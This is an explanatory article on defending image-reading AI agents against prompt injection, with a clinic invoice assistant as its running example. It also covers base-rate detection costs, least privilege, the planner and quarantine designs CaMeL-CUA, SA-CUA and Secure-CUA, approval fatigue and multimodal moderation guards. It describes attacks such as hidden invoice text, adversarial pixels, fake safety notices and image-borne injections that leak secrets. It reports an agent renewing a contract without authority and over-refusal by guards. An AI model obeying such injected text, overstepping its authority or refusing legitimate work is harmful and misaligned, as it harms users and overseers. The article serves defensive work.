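A model that ignored every instruction in a picture would be safe from prompt injection, but it would often be useless. A robot has to obey a "Road closed" sign even if its user said to drive on. Similarly, a filter that deleted all instructions could hurt someone by removing "Take one tablet twice a day" from a prescription.

Chang and colleagues use the term trust-boundary confusion for cases where an agent cannot reliably tell whether to follow a user's request or a conflicting instruction in its surroundings. In their example, a "turn right" sign might direct cars around a roadblock, point to a parking lot unrelated to the trip, or come from someone who wants to send the car off a cliff. The wording is the same in all three cases, so no classifier could tell them apart by the text alone.

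The tested agents either edited pictures or planned household tasks for a robot. Each picture contained either a helpful notice, such as a copyright warning or a sign that a microwave was out of order, or a misleading instruction. An attack counted as successful if the agent's plan was closer to the injected goal than to the user's, a looser standard than requiring the agent to carry out the injected action.

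Their defense uses three model calls:

1. The first call lists all the text, signs and symbols in the picture, without judging them.
2. The second compares the list with the user's request and a set of rules for the setting, and labels what it finds helpful or misleading.
3. The third plans the action. If the label is "helpful", it follows the sign in place of the user's request. If the label is "misleading", it ignores the sign.

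| Model | Misleading instructions followed, before → after | Helpful notices followed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% → 0.7% | 65.0% → 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.7% → 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% → 0.7% | 45.3% → 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% → 3.3% | 9.3% → 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 3.0% → 38.0% |

Before the defense was added, GPT-5 looked perfectly safe only because it ignored nearly everything in the picture, including warnings it needed. The defense greatly reduced this problem. In a separate test on GPT-4o, the vision-based filter stopped every misleading instruction but also removed every helpful notice. All the models here are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring misleading instructions while still using helpful notices, even without a defense.

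The three-call defense still let through 34% to 56% of misleading attacks that used pixel patterns tuned on Qwen2.5-VL, far more than plain JPEG compression did. The paper's conclusion that its method reduces misleading injections to below 3% therefore applies to readable signs, but not to every kind of attack tested. A pipeline could compress the image first and then make the three calls, though the extra calls might be too slow for a moving car.

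Attackers also have an obvious reason to target the second call. If someone writes a convincing fake safety notice, the defense may label it helpful and drop the user's request. Chang and colleagues recognize that official-sounding language could exploit this. For documents, a simple rule would limit the damage. Text in a file could make the model stop or ask a question, but could never authorize it to send, delete or pay for anything. A fake "Do not process" stamp could then delay an invoice but not redirect the payment. This rule is harder to apply to driving, because the safe response to a sign is sometimes to turn.

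### Ten attacks in a million images

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million images, 10 are malicious and 999,990 are harmless. On average, the detector produces

$$0.95\times 10=9.5\ \text{real alerts}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01\times 999{,}990\approx 10{,}000\ \text{false alarms}$$

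The chance that any one alert is real is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5+9{,}999.9}\approx 0.095\%$$

or about one in 1,050. If a person needs one minute to check each alert, the million images produce about 167 hours of work, and one attack in twenty still gets through.

Changing the assumptions shows what would help:

| Situation, per million images | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alerts for each real attack |
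|---|---|---|---|
| One attack in 100,000, 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10,000 | 1,050 |
| One attack in 100,000, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 1,000 | 106 |
| One attack in 100,000, two detectors must agree | 9.0 | 100 | 12 |
| One attack in 1,000, 1% false alarms | 950 | 9,990 | 12 |

The estimated benefit of requiring two detectors to agree depends on their mistakes being unrelated. If both flag prescriptions because prescriptions contain commands, the second detector will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

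The last row shows why the source of a file matters. Attacks are probably more common in unsolicited email, job applications and an opponent's court filings than in scans from the clinic's own machine. The same detector is much more useful on the first group, so it makes sense to lower its threshold there.

The 95% is the least certain number in the calculation. It applies only to attacks that resemble the ones in the test, and a real attacker can change the wording and try again. If each new version had an independent 5% chance of going undetected, 20 versions would give the attacker a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

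### Blocking, warning or reducing permissions

Under the first set of assumptions, blocking every flagged image rejects about 1,050 harmless images for each attack it stops. If each wrongly rejected invoice costs the clinic $5 in staff time, blocking is worthwhile only if an average attack would cost more than about $5,260. That could be true for a system that pays bills automatically, but probably not for one that only writes summaries.

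A warning is less disruptive than blocking an image, but staff who have dismissed many false warnings will probably dismiss a real one too. Showing the suspicious sentence and its place on the page helps, because staff can see that "Take one tablet twice a day" belongs on a prescription. When the warning is about a pixel pattern, there is no sentence to show, so staff have nothing to judge.

Reducing permissions is often the best response to a weak alert. The model still summarizes the flagged invoice, but it can't send email, open links or look up other patients while it does so. A false alarm causes almost no disruption, because a summary rarely needs those permissions. If each false alarm cost 10 cents, the measure would pay for itself once an average attack would cause more than about $105 of preventable harm.

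A clinic that processes 20,000 images a year would expect one attack every five years and about four false alarms a week. It could automatically restrict the model after each alert and have a person check the flagged page before anyone acts on the summary.

Restricting a model's tools isn't enough when its answer can itself cause harm. Taking away the model's email access doesn't help a patient whose scan it has wrongly described as healthy. When screening flags a medical image, the clinic should hold back the model's answer and have a doctor read the original scan.

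## Limiting what a model can do after reading an untrusted image

If the injection detector misses the gray sentence on the clinic's invoice and the model follows it, the harm depends on which files and tools the clinic has given the assistant. If the assistant can only write a summary, the summary may be false. If it operates a browser for the clerk, it can do most of what the clerk can do. OpenAI says this could include forwarding a sensitive email, sending money or deleting files in the cloud.

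OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. The clinic can work this out without knowing how likely an attack is or what the hidden sentence would contain.

### From the invoice to a stranger's inbox

To leak patients' records, an attack needs an untrusted image, a model that reads it, private data within the model's reach, a tool that can send the data and a recipient outside the clinic. Breaking the chain at any point stops the leak, but each break has a cost:

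| Where the clinic breaks the chain | Why the leak fails | What the clinic gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Between image and model | The model never reads the sentence | Staff have to type in outside invoices |
| Between model and private data | The assistant has no other patients' records to send | It can't match the invoice to a patient's file |
| Between data and tool | The records can't leave the session | Staff send every email themselves |
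| Between tool and recipient | Mail goes only to addresses on the clinic's list | Staff have to approve each new address |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent.

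The invoice already has the first two properties, because it comes from outside and contains a patient's address. But whoever wrote the gray sentence probably knows what else is on the page, so the clinic mainly has to protect its other records.

The rule doesn't cover everything. Meta notes that an agent can satisfy it and still make mistakes or give a misleading answer.

### Least privilege and restricted destinations

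Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. The invoice assistant needs one page and one form, so it shouldn't run under the clerk's account, where it could open everything the clerk can. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a specific task and service. It also advises placing each limit close to the system it protects. For example, the payment system itself should reject any transfer the agent requests above the allowed amount.

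A list of permitted tools can still be too broad. In one of OpenAI's examples, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor and amount may be acceptable, but nobody has authorized the agent to enter into a contract. This example involves no attacker, so the same limits also contain ordinary mistakes.

An agent without an email tool can still leak data if it can open web pages. A web address can include a patient's name, and the site's owner receives that address when the agent opens it. Meta therefore suggests letting an agent open only addresses from trusted sources and blocking any that it constructs itself. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a check that ChatGPT uses to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then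 either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. In the Trail of Bits calendar theft, a list of approved recipients would have stopped the email even though the software approved tool calls automatically.

An approved recipient can still receive data the user didn't mean to share. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some supplier invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable.

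To catch this, software has to track what went into the report. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Separating the planner from the picture

A stricter design uses two models. The planner chooses actions and controls the tools but never reads untrusted content. A second, quarantined model reads that content without access to tools and can return only short answers in a fixed format. For the invoice total, it can return only a number, so the gray sentence can't reach the planner.

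This works best when tools have clearly named inputs. An email tool has separate fields for the recipient, subject and text, so software can control what goes into each. But an agent that operates a computer through screenshots issues commands such as "click at this point". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under it. The agent needs the screenshot to decide where to click, and the screenshot mixes the application's own buttons with advertisements, reviews and messages from strangers.

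An attacker can interfere with which action an agent chooses or where on the screen it acts. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. Text in the review might lead the agent to change the Title field instead. Even if the agent chooses the right field, a misleading advertisement might make it click in the wrong place.

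Foerster and colleagues' system, CaMeL-CUA, deals with the first problem by writing the whole plan before any model looks at the screen. The plan has to allow for everything that might appear, so it contains about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four in a set of tasks that use ordinary software tools. Injected text can't add a step to the plan, but a deceptive page can still mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and steer the program into the wrong branch. The extra checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. Choudhary and colleagues later made the system click the wrong button in four of five runs without changing its plan.

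The design also reduces usefulness more than the paper's main result suggests. Foerster and colleagues report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection. The protected system completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on a single attempt.

### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

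Later designs let the planner use the screen but cover the parts that outsiders can write to. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a web page's underlying code to find reviews, comments and advertisements, and replaces them with labeled placeholders. The planner can still use the buttons and ask a quarantined model about the hidden text. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests. On ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

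All of this depends on correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues mainly assume that a site's owner supplies them, but also report good results when a model infers them. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, tested this kind of automatic labeling, which left 37% or 44% of the untrusted free text visible, depending on the model. Their own system, SA-CUA, masks the whole screen, then reveals only what its rules identify as trusted. It left no untrusted free text visible on 160 test screens, but hid 62% or 77% of the trusted items.

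Restricting the format of an answer doesn't make the answer true. An attacker's email address is still a valid email address, and the same goes for a bank account number on an invoice. SA-CUA therefore compares such a value with an independent source, such as the user's contact book, before the planner can act on it. Seip and colleagues report these results with the model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

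| Test | No protection | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks mixed into a task: successful attacks | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| The same tests: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Attacks that swap in a false value: successful attacks | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The same tests: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary computer tasks without attacks: completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
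| Nikolić and colleagues' web tasks without attacks: completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA loses few completed tasks when it can check the values it needs, as in the first two sets of tests. It loses almost half in the last two sets, partly because some of those tasks require acting on information that no other source can confirm. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect confidentiality, so the agent could still put private information in a public post.

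Secure-CUA reduces task completion much less than CaMeL-CUA does. Before each action, its planner looks at a masked screen and writes a short program that fixes in advance which questions to ask about the hidden content and how to use the answers. Another model then finds where to click, also using the masked screen. Across 400 web tasks and three newer models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. It took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Results varied widely, from a gain of 20.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash on one site to a loss of 13.4 points for Claude Opus 5 in another setting.

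These runs contained no attacks. The argument for Secure-CUA's safety is a proof that assumes the labels are correct, and Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labeling rules by hand.

A scanned invoice has no underlying code to separate the supplier's text from anyone else's, so the clinic has to treat the whole image as untrusted, but it can trust its own payment form. A quarantined model could extract the supplier, amount, date and account number, and the planner could fill in the form without receiving the image.

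### The same model in different software

In July 2026, researchers showed that AI code-review tools never opened image files that a coding agent could read, according to OffSeq's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets*. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the coding tool had more influence on whether secrets leaked than the model did. Claude Sonnet leaked them in Cursor and Antigravity but refused in Anthropic's Claude Code.

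A larger test supports the same conclusion for one model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 19.03% of injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access in OpenAI's Codex, but only 5.83% succeeded when Codex automatically reviewed its actions. For the newest Claude models, the rate was 0.09% without additional safeguards and zero with them, so the safeguards had little left to prevent. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer before the results were published.

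### Do people read what they approve?

Confirmation protects the clinic only if the clerk reads the request. People tend to stop paying close attention after many prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

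Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Even so, the figures suggest that a person adds little as a second line of defense.

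People do better when the prompt explains more. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
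| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With only 20 people per version, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Also, every other request the volunteers saw was harmful. A clinic might see a harmful request once every few years, so its staff would be in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones.

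In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who set rules in advance blocked unrequested actions about 20 percentage points less often than people who approved every action individually. The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through.

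Poor approval prompts and constant ones also make each other worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence of what users want. It recommends stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

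The clinic should therefore decide as much as possible in advance, for example by always blocking emails to unknown addresses and letting the model fill in drafts without approval. A clerk who gets two approval prompts a week, each showing the recipient and the full message, has a reasonable chance of noticing a message that shouldn't be sent.

### Keeping the image that the model received

If something goes wrong, the clinic needs to know whether the agent only attempted a harmful action or completed it. OpenAI's minimum log includes who started the task, which agent ran it, the action it took and the destination, who or what approved the action, and what changed as a result.

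For an agent that reads images, the log should also record exactly which image the model received. The original invoice may not show the instruction that the model followed, because resizing can change what is readable. The clinic could store the original once, with the resizing settings and software version needed to recreate the model's copy. If the provider prepares the image, the clinic may not be able to recreate it. Screenshots have no original, so the software has to save each one when it takes it. At 30 steps per invoice and 20 invoices a day, that is 600 screenshots a day, many showing patients' details.

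OpenAI warns that keeping prompts and other content can create privacy obligations. The clinic could delete routine screenshots after a few weeks, keep only those linked to an alert or a disputed payment, and limit access to the people who investigate incidents. If it deleted screenshots too soon, investigators could see what the agent clicked but not what it was responding to.

### Two settings for the invoice assistant

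Suppose the clinic's payment system rejects transfers above $5,000, and the clerk's mailbox contains letters about 3,000 patients. In the first setting, the assistant can read the invoice and fill in a payment form, which the clerk checks and submits. It can't access the mailbox or the web. In the second, it can also search the mailbox and send email from the clerk's address.

| Worst outcome | May only fill in the form | May also use email |
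|---|---|---|
| Private data leaving the clinic | None | Letters about 3,000 patients |
| Money lost | One payment of up to $5,000 | The same, plus anything patients pay in response to false requests from the clinic's address |
| Last chance to stop it | When the clerk checks the form | Before the email goes out, if the software asks |
| Repair | Correct the form, or try to recover the payment | The clinic can't take back what a stranger has read |

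The form-only setting still allows fraud, because the gray sentence could make the assistant enter a different bank account number. Software can catch this by comparing the account number with the one in the clinic's supplier records. If they differ, the clerk should call the supplier on the phone number already on file, since the phone number on the invoice may be false too.

In the email setting, a confirmation prompt would stop the leak about 14% of the time if the clerk performed like Anthropic's testers, and about 76% of the time if the clerk performed like Hossain and colleagues' best group. Removing the assistant's access to the mailbox would help far more, because it could then leak only the invoice it was reading. It could still send false payment requests.

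If the clinic only needs to send invoice totals to its accountant, software can hard-code the accountant's address and build the message from the checked amount on the form. At worst, the email would then give the accountant a wrong total.

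## Moderating content whose meaning depends on text and image together

An assistant with few permissions can still receive a hateful meme or answer a dangerous question about a photograph. Moderation is meant to catch such content, and this is hardest when a picture changes the meaning of the words beside it.

### Three situations

Disallowed text can be inside an image, such as a screenshot of a threat. The words break the rules wherever they appear, so OCR and an ordinary text filter can often find them. An image can also break the rules by itself, as a photograph of sexual abuse does regardless of its caption.

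In the third situation, the picture and the words are harmless separately but harmful together. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Many people photograph rooftops, and the sentence could be about skydiving. Together, they suggest that the writer may be thinking of suicide.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) requires that the text in such cases seem harmless to someone who hasn't seen the image. A question about staying undetected doesn't meet this requirement, even when paired with a photograph of security cameras, because the words already suggest evasion and a text filter could catch them.

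### Why two separate scores aren't enough

Suppose an image classifier gives the rooftop photograph a risk score of 0.1, a text filter gives the sentence 0.1, and the service blocks anything above 0.5. A common way to combine the scores is to take the higher one:

$$\max(0.1,\ 0.1)=0.1$$

The post passes easily. Treating the scores as independent probabilities raises the result only to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The service could lower its threshold to 0.05, but it would then block every picture or sentence that scores 0.1.

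A different formula wouldn't help either. If the same sentence appears under a photograph of a parachute that also scores 0.1, the two posts have identical pairs of scores, so any rule that uses only those scores must treat them alike. To tell the posts apart, a moderation system has to examine the picture and the sentence together.

The Hateful Memes dataset, which Douwe Kiela and others published in 2020, made this problem well known. It includes hateful memes and versions of them made harmless by changing the picture or caption, so a classifier can't do well by judging the picture or the caption alone. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues point out in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) that the dataset covers only hate speech.

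Taking the higher of the image and text scores can also block harmless requests. A photograph of a historical atrocity might score 0.9, and the rule would block it even if a student only asked when the event took place.

### Four places to check

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter after OCR | Disallowed words in a picture | Pictures without words, and most joint meaning |
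| Image classifier | Pictures that break the rules by themselves | Harm that depends on the caption or question |
| Guard model that receives both | Potentially all three situations | Anything its training or its policy leaves out |
| Check on the model's answer | Harm that appears once the model responds | Harm in the input, which has already reached the model |

A pipeline can use several of these, but the guard should always receive the same version of the image as the main model, for the reasons that made resized images dangerous in the Trail of Bits demonstrations. For Llama Guard 4, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends keeping the resolution and aspect ratio the same for both models.

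Checking the model's answer can make a joint case easier to moderate. In one of Palaskar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the steps that a person like the one in the picture would take, and the model starts to explain how to intercept someone's communications. The question isn't suspicious, but the answer names the attack, so even a text filter might catch it. Checking the answer doesn't make the rooftop example easier, because the model's reply that it's good to try new things looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the photograph.

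According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, when an application displays an answer as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only after the whole answer is ready. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard called ResponseGuard that runs after every completed sentence. It checks the request, the image and the answer so far, and stops the main model if the risk score passes a threshold, though the user may already have read the earlier sentences.

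### Giving a guard model its rules

A developer gives Llama Guard 4 its policy as ordinary text in the prompt. The policy is a numbered list of forbidden categories with optional descriptions, and the conversation and any images follow it. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" and the numbers of the violated categories. The developer leaves out the assistant's reply when checking a user's message, but includes both when checking the reply, because the user's message may change what the reply means.

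Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard from the French company Mistral that instead answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether the content promotes violence. Before choosing a word, the model calculates a raw score *z* for "yes" and another for "no". Software turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

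If "no" leads by 2.2, *s* is about 0.1. The standard threshold is 0.5, but an operator can lower it for self-harm and raise it for swearing, which a plain "safe" or "unsafe" answer doesn't allow. Operators should retest their thresholds after every update. OpenAI, for example, plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibrating.

The amount of detail in the policy greatly affects how models moderate. Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models either short definitions of Bluesky's moderation labels or the definitions plus detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed version roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and improved their F1 scores by up to 25%.

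A guard may also miss harms that its rules don't cover. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one from Ant Group that checks content against each current rule and may label other risks "safe". It doesn't always follow new rules either. When the researchers changed the rules during testing, its slower reasoning mode was right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B.

A guard that receives both the picture and the text may not have learned to combine them. When Calvi and colleagues prepared their image data, they labeled a combination unsafe if either part was unsafe. Examples labeled this way can't teach the guard that two safe parts may be unsafe together, and they may teach it to flag the student's history question.

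### What the guard models cover

Llama Guard 4, Google's ShieldGemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation model are older systems that are useful for comparison. The 2026 guards in the table were trained to follow custom rules.

| Guard | Inputs | Categories | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation (2024) | Text, images or both | 13 for text, 6 of which also cover images | A flag and a score for each category |
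| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | Images | Sexual content, dangerous content and violence; developers can supply others | Scores |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Text, alone or with images | 14, including hate, self-harm, privacy and elections | "Safe" or "unsafe", with categories |
| SingGuard (June 2026) | Text, images and the assistant's answer | More than 80 risk types, plus custom rules | A label and the violated rule, with reasoning if needed |
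| Shieldstral (July 2026) | Text, an image or both | Any yes-or-no question | A score |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (August 2026) | Text, with at most one image, and the assistant's answer | 24 listed categories, including privacy, fraud and malware, plus custom rules | "Safe" or "unsafe", with optional categories and reasoning |

OpenAI's multimodal moderation model checks images for violence, graphic violence, sexual content and three kinds of self-harm, but it checks only text for hate, harassment, illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. If a developer submits only a photograph of a hateful banner, the hate score will be 0. A separate field lists the inputs each score applies to, and only this field shows whether a 0 means "checked and found nothing" or "not checked". Running OCR on the banner and submitting the words as text would partly make up for the missing image check.

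Meta says Llama Guard 4 isn't designed to classify images without text, that the text should be in English, and that it doesn't support images made by generative AI. The last limit is a problem for a service that accepts pictures from the public. By contrast, Google's *ShieldGemma model card* says ShieldGemma 2 covers both natural and synthetic images, and recommends it as an input filter for vision-language models or an output filter for image generators. But ShieldGemma 2 labels images, so it can't judge a caption.

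None of the three has an obvious replacement from its own developer. Google lists only two generations of ShieldGemma, Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as its latest safeguard model, and the date-stamped version of the multimodal model in OpenAI's *Moderations* is from September 2024. Newer guard models come mostly from other companies. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) extends this kind of moderation to video and audio.

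### How much joint harm the models miss

To test what images and text mean together, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple paired 8,187 real photographs with written queries covering 15 kinds of harm. People rated each photograph, each query and each combination as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content mentions something harmful without promoting it, as educational material often does.

The 17 models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, the models plotted in the paper gave the right rating about 90% of the time. When the picture and text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, they were right only 20% to 55% of the time. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a "borderline" rating for an unsafe pair counted as wrong, even though a cautious service might still send it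 to a reviewer.

In 34% of the errors on joint cases, the model had rated both the picture and the text correctly. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one of them, so better reading of pictures and text would probably also help. Asking the model to assess the picture, the text and the combination step by step raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 45.8 to 54.4 but slightly lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

On the simpler question of whether a pair was unsafe, the best models reached an F1 of 74.6, compared with 91 for people. The human figure is slightly inflated because the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own vote.

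*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests newer models on a related problem, in which several harmless images become harmful as a set. Its percentages fit a test of 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets. These are the results when the researchers joined the images of each set into one:

| Model | Harmful sets missed | Harmless sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | 83.6% | 3.5% |
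| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.6% | 9.8% |

The general-purpose models found far more of the harm than OpenAI's dedicated moderation model, but flagged almost three times as many harmless sets. The moderation model may have missed so much partly because most of its categories don't apply to images. All three general-purpose models now have successors, which may do better.

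### Wrongful flags on real posts

An overcautious guard can score well on tests full of harmful examples. Majumdar and colleagues therefore collected 4,000 real posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. One thousand were a random sample, and people judged 2.7% of them harmful. Another thousand came from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities, and all of those were harmless.

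| System | Harmful random posts missed | Flags on random posts that were wrong | Organizations' posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 33% | 45% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 58% | 91% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 50% | 84% | 4.5% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 4% | 93% | 7.3% |
| Bluesky's own system | 88% | 0% | 0% |

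Shieldstral missed almost no harmful posts, but only because it flagged 34% of the random sample. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but missed most of the harmful ones. The random sample had fewer than 30 harmful posts, so one post changes the share missed by about four percentage points, and the gap between Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 may be due to chance. The figures for wrongful flags are more reliable because they are based on many more posts.

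The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guards, since Meta built Llama Guard 4 to check conversations with AI systems rather than social media posts. The test also doesn't separate posts whose meaning depends on both text and image from posts whose meaning is clear from one alone.

Wrongful blocking can also be rare. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guards blocked 0.11% to 0.60% of harmless multimodal queries in real traffic, but 6% to 15% of harmless text questions that researchers had written to look harmful. A vendor can therefore quote very different error rates for the same product, depending on the test.

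For a clinic, the most relevant results come from a test without images. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested guard models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and 1,000 ordinary clinical ones. OpenAI's moderation model wrongly blocked only two of the ordinary questions but missed 54% of the high-risk ones. A small version of Llama Guard 3 caught far more of the high-risk questions but wrongly blocked 7.4% of the ordinary ones.

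### Charts, screenshots and long documents

There is some evidence on how often guards wrongly flag documents. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, gave NVIDIA's guard and Llama Guard 4 three collections that they treated as entirely harmless:

| Harmless material | Nemotron 3.5 flagged | Llama Guard 4 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with pictures and charts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
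| Questions about scanned documents | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Science diagrams | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Nemotron's rate of wrongful flags averaged 3.0%, but it was 6% on scanned documents, four times Llama Guard 4's 1.5%. Singh and colleagues suggest that documents may resemble private material, and privacy is one of Nemotron's categories. At these rates, a clinic that processes 20,000 page images a year would get 1,200 wrongful flags from Nemotron and 300 from Llama Guard 4.

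Multi-page files make this worse, because one flagged page may hold up the whole file. If each page has an independent 6% chance of a wrongful flag, the chance for a ten-page file is

$$1-0.94^{10}\approx 46\%$$

Wrongful flags probably cluster in the same files, as missed names do, so the true share would be lower.

These collections contain no harmful content, so they can't be used to measure how much of it a guard misses. A chart might support a hateful claim by cutting off part of its axis, or a screenshot might combine a harmless photograph with a threatening message in another window. None of the benchmarks above reports results for such cases. Nemotron's training data also includes documents, charts and diagrams as examples of safe content, which reduces wrongful flags but might train the model to classify anything that looks professional as safe.

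There is even less evidence on harm spread over several pages. A photograph of a house on page 2 and a list of the times its owner is away on page 7 could help a burglar, though each page looks ordinary. Nemotron accepts only one image, so it can't compare the pages, and Singh and colleagues list multi-page documents as outside its scope. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* is the closest test, but its images are scenes rather than pages. A developer could give a guard a text summary of the earlier pages along with each new one, but the summary may leave out the photograph of the house.

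### Quoted slurs and anatomy diagrams

A newspaper page might show a photo of a slur sprayed on a wall, with an article about the arrest below it. OCR will find the slur, and a word list will flag it. A system has to read the article as well as the text in the photo to recognize that the newspaper is reporting the insult rather than making it.

The models in Palaskar and colleagues' test tended to rate a combination of text and image as unsafe whenever one part was unsafe, even when the whole was harmless, such as educational material about history. Telling a model to be more helpful can reduce unnecessary refusals, but it can also lead the model to answer more dangerous questions. A change in instructions cut Gemini 1.5's refusal rate from 62.4% to 10.4% for borderline but legitimate questions, and from 90.8% to 53.9% for unsafe ones.

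A classifier can label an image correctly even when the policy for that label is wrong for the setting. OpenAI's guide shows a frame from a war film that scores about 0.86 for violence. The frame belongs in that category, which covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury. The service still has to decide whether its users may see such films. A clinic's photograph of a wound would fit the category equally well.

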